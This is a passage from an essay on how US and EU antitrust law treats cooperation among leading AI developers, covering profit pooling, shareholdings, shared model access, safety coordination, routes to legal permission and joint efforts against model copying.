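If companies separately sign the Windfall Clause, which commits them to donate some of their profits to outsiders, they make no agreement with competitors for Section 1 to prohibit. They also keep most of their incentive to compete. A developer that donates 20% of its profit still keeps $8 from a price cut that earns it $10 and costs its rival $10.

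Bova and colleagues' version is riskier, because the pledge binds only if every competitor signs, which makes it an agreement among competitors. A court would probably still judge it under the rule of reason, as long as the companies didn't fix prices or limit products. The companies could reduce the risk further by reporting their profits only to the distributor's accountants, so they learned nothing about each other's business.

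**Pooling profits among rivals.** If two developers each pay 20% of their profit to the other, the one that makes the same price cut gains only $6. It pays its rival $2 of its $10 gain, and it receives $2 less from the rival, whose profit has fallen by $10. If each pays half, the developer gains nothing from the price cut.

The Supreme Court ruled against an arrangement of this kind in Citizen Publishing Co. v. United States (1969). The only two daily newspapers in Tucson, Arizona, had kept separate newsrooms since 1940 but set their prices together and divided their combined profits by a fixed ratio. The Court held that the price-fixing was illegal and that pooling profits reduced the newspapers' incentive to compete for readers and advertisers.

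Four decades later, judges took a more cautious view of a smaller arrangement. Before a 2003 strike in southern California, several supermarket chains agreed that any chain that gained more than its usual share of sales would pay the others 15% of the extra revenue. A chain that normally made 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of sales would keep only 5, so the agreement could remove most of the reward for winning customers.

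In California v. Safeway (2011), a federal appeals court nevertheless declined to condemn the agreement without a full examination, because it would end soon after the strike, other supermarkets were still competing, and the effect on prices was uncertain. The decision showed that sharing revenue is not always illegal per se, though the court did not declare this agreement lawful.

A profit pool among the leading AI developers would look more like the Tucson agreement than the supermarkets' agreement, since it would last for years and cover much of the market. The developers could bring it closer to the supermarkets' agreement by sharing a small percentage, setting an early end date and leaving strong competitors outside. But the race models suggest that a pact calms a race only if the shared percentage is large and every developer that could win has joined.

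A better compromise would be to share only extraordinary profits. If two developers shared only profits above $1 trillion a year, for example, they would keep the full $10 from today's price cut, so they would still compete as usual. But they would have less reason to compete to build a system that profitable, and a court might count this as harm to innovation.

**Holding shares in one another.** The Clayton Act, another antitrust statute, prohibits stock acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition, even if the buyer does not gain control. Between 1917 and 1919, the chemical company du Pont bought a 23% stake in General Motors, which bought paint and fabrics from du Pont. The government sued in 1949, and in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled the holding illegal. The Court also held that the government could challenge an old purchase when the threat to competition appeared later.

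That rule is a particular problem for an advance agreement. Two developers might exchange 10% stakes while they have many competitors, and a court might order them to sell the stakes years later, when one of them has won and the stakes matter.

The Clayton Act exempts stock that a company buys solely as an investment and does not use to reduce competition, so non-voting shares are safer. A right to appoint directors is much riskier, because the law generally bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two large competitors, even without proof of harm. Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, left Apple's board in 2009 while regulators were examining the overlap between the companies.

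A developer that licenses its model to anyone on the same published terms is selling a product, which is usually lawful even when competitors buy it. If the leading developers gave access only to one another, regulators could raise the same objection they made to the laser eye surgery pool, whose members could keep outsiders from getting a licence. Rivals with early access would also learn what a company will soon be able to sell. The developers could limit this risk by giving access only to researchers who have no say over prices or launch dates.

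Fear of antitrust law may already limit such access. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have left unreleased models out of their 2025 safety tests partly because of regulators.

Developers can share safety tests, accident reports and methods for controlling models without agreeing on what to sell or when. Such sharing fits the law that protected Sematech's joint research, although that law excludes agreements to limit output. The companies would need to leave out prices, release dates and plans for computing power.

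Safety standards can still hurt competitors. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a fire safety association's meeting with supporters, who voted to keep plastic pipe out of the association's influential building code. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that the association's role in setting safety rules did not make the manufacturer in the case immune from antitrust law. AI developers could similarly misuse a standard by requiring tests that only the largest companies could afford.

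| What the developers share | Legal risk | Safest form |
|---|---|---|
| Safety knowledge | Low | Publish the results and leave out business plans |
| Profits, with outsiders | Low if each company signs separately | Separate contracts with a distributor |
| Access to models | Low if open to all, higher if only members get it | The same published terms for everyone |
| Ownership | Moderate to high, and it can rise later | Small stakes without votes or board seats |
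| Profits, with one another | High | A small share of extraordinary profits |

The legal risk is highest where sharing would do most to reduce racing between the developers. In Tan's model, an equal split of the prize removes the incentive to go first, but a lawyer would see that split as ending competition. Sharing access is a partial exception, because a winner that licensed its system to everyone would spread power within the group and outside it at fairly low legal risk. However, it would give up more of its advantage than most companies would accept.

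OpenAI's Charter promise to stop competing with another project and start assisting it also carries a legal risk. Felstead points out that OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but that helping a rival would require the rival's consent. If OpenAI did help, the two companies might be making an illegal agreement.

### Five ways to get permission

The quickest way to get permission is to ask the Justice Department for a business review letter. The owners of the MPEG-2 video patents got theirs about two months after asking. In July 2020 the department approved a plan by Eli Lilly and several other drug companies to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments for COVID-19. Nobody knew then which treatments would work, and the companies wanted to be ready to produce the successful ones. They promised not to share information about prices.

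AI developers could describe a plan for sharing access or safety knowledge in the same way. They would have to request a review before starting, because the department reviews only proposed conduct. A letter would not have prevented four subscribers, or a state attorney general, from suing.

New guidelines would help more companies at once. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 because they considered them outdated. In 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into whether to replace them, and several submissions asked for protection for AI safety work.

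The old guidelines would have suited AI poorly. They offered a safe zone for joint research if at least three other independent groups could do comparable work. An agreement among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have qualified only if at least three other developers had similar ability. The race models support including every developer able to win, but an agreement that did so could not have qualified.

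The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers stronger protection. It lets the US government organise voluntary agreements among companies to meet defence needs, and gives the companies a legal defence against antitrust suits over actions taken under them. The attorney general must first find that no plan less harmful to competition would work, and officials supervise the companies' meetings. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate companies that made and distributed medical supplies.

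Officials could probably justify an agreement to share information about attacks or dangerous abilities on national defence grounds, but they would find it harder to justify one that required companies to divide their profits. Such agreements also expire after five years unless the government renews them, so one signed in 2027 would not reliably protect a payment due in 2060.

The White House accord gives the companies no such protection. In 1940, oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support its price argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court replied that officials could not make an illegal agreement lawful by tolerating it. Only Congress, or someone it has authorized, can do that.

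A statute would be the most secure solution. Congress could order developers to stop at certain thresholds, and companies are not conspiring when they each obey the law. Congress could also permit voluntary agreements. Felstead suggests extending the cooperative research law to cover limits on output that address specific dangers, if the limits are temporary, public and open to review. Congress's 2015 exemption for companies that share information about cyberattacks is another possible model.

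Congress has legalised profit pooling before. In 1970, a year after the Tucson decision, it passed the Newspaper Preservation Act, which let competing newspapers combine their businesses if one was likely to fail, as long as they kept separate newsrooms. Legislators accepted some loss of competition to preserve a second editorial voice. AI developers would have to convince Congress that easing the race between them, or sharing the profits with the public, also justifies some loss of competition.

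Companies may lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying since 1961. Even the Buist plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

It is uncertain whether a statute will become law. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that in September the vice president emphasised that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, as Parekh notes, but Trump could veto what they pass.

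Developers that sell in Europe also need to satisfy EU law. A regulation in force from July 2023 until June 2035 exempts joint research between competitors if their combined market share is no more than 25%. Every member must have full access to the final results, so the exemption requires a form of sharing. It does not cover agreements that the members use to limit their sales or to stop unrelated research.

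Three leading AI developers would probably exceed the 25% limit in at least some markets. They would then have to judge for themselves whether the agreement met four conditions in the EU treaty. The agreement must bring economic or technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, include only the restrictions it needs and leave real competition in place.

These rules may be more favorable to safety agreements than American law is. In its 2023 guidelines, the European Commission accepts that consumers can benefit from an improvement to society as a whole, if the people who benefit largely include the product's buyers. The guidelines discuss this mainly for environmental and social goals. An AI company's customers, like everyone else, would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but nobody has tested whether this argument would work for AI.

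### Protection for safety, or cover for a cartel?

Before the 2026 talks began, Anthropic had asked for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are lawful, a request quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). By October 2026, AI companies had gone further and asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. Law360 reports both the request and the administration's criticism of it in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

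The argument for some protection from antitrust law is that competitors cannot solve this problem separately. In Gan's model, most of the danger remains if only one lab slows down. Anthropic's 14-day wait also shows how little a company may offer alone. Felstead supports a narrow exemption for these reasons but opposes a general one because the AI industry is already concentrated.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put a question to antitrust experts, and its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that the most common view was to reject an exemption but welcome guidance, for example through prompt business review letters. One expert recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another warned that if courts began to excuse harm to competition for the sake of safety, companies would ask them to weigh many other social goals.

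The experts prefer guidance, but guidance only explains how an agency interprets the law. It cannot overrule the engineers' case or prevent private lawsuits. It would be most useful for safety research, which is probably already lawful, and least useful for a binding slowdown or a profit pool.

Critics see the talks as an attempt to form a cartel. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei wants to slow. Karpf also questions whether the industry should police itself at all. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, their proposal was a bid to write the rules in their own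 favour.

*White House AI Accord Raises Monopoly Fears* (Chen, 2026) reports that 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to pass safety and transparency rules without shielding the leading companies from competition. Their position could matter even if the federal government approved an agreement, because states can bring antitrust cases themselves.

Not every large company wanted to join a slowdown. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, compares the idea to the cartel of oil-exporting countries and reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, did not want to take part. Meta did sign the White House accord two weeks later, but a company that is behind gives up much less by promising audits than by promising not to catch up.

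The critics are right that an agreement can do harm even when the companies sincerely care about safety. A limit on progress could protect the leaders' profits, and an antitrust exemption would weaken customers' main legal defence. But Sacks's test is unfair to a company that fears losing its place to less careful rivals, because the company would have that fear whether its motives were good or bad.

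If slower competition let developers charge more, they could answer the objection better by paying the increase into a public fund or lowering their prices. This would show that they were not slowing down for money. It would not be a legal defence, because customers can still sue over a restriction on competition when the companies give the proceeds away, but it might help persuade Congress to allow the slowdown.

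### Working together against copying

The developers have already cooperated in a way that may keep others out. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they had founded with Microsoft. They wanted to detect attempts to copy one of their models by training another on large numbers of its answers. The companies were particularly concerned about Chinese developers.

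The companies have legitimate reasons to cooperate. Copying on this scale breaks their terms of service and often involves fake accounts, and the copied model may lack the original's safeguards. A copier blocked by one company can move to another, so sharing warnings is useful, as it is with credit card fraud. Each company may also refuse to serve a customer that breaks its rules.

The legal risk would grow if the companies agreed on whom to refuse. Competitors that jointly deny a rival something it needs may be organising an illegal boycott, especially if they control most of the supply. They would therefore be safer sharing evidence of an attack and letting each company decide how to respond. They would also need to define copying narrowly, because a small developer may have honest reasons to test a competitor's model thousands of times.

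Even a lawful arrangement could widen the gap between the group and everyone else by reducing copying, which helps open-weight developers keep up with the leaders and hold down their prices. However, nobody has measured how much of outsiders' progress comes from copying.

It could also speed up the race, because companies that set their research budgets separately spend more when less of their work leaks, as in the economists' model discussed alongside Sematech.

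The companies could limit the harm to competition by opening membership to any developer that follows the same rules, including makers of open-weight models. Small companies would benefit from the warnings too, because they have even fewer staff to watch for fake accounts. But a Chinese developer that the members suspect of copying would probably stay outside, even though it is one of the competitors that a slowdown or sharing agreement would most need to include.
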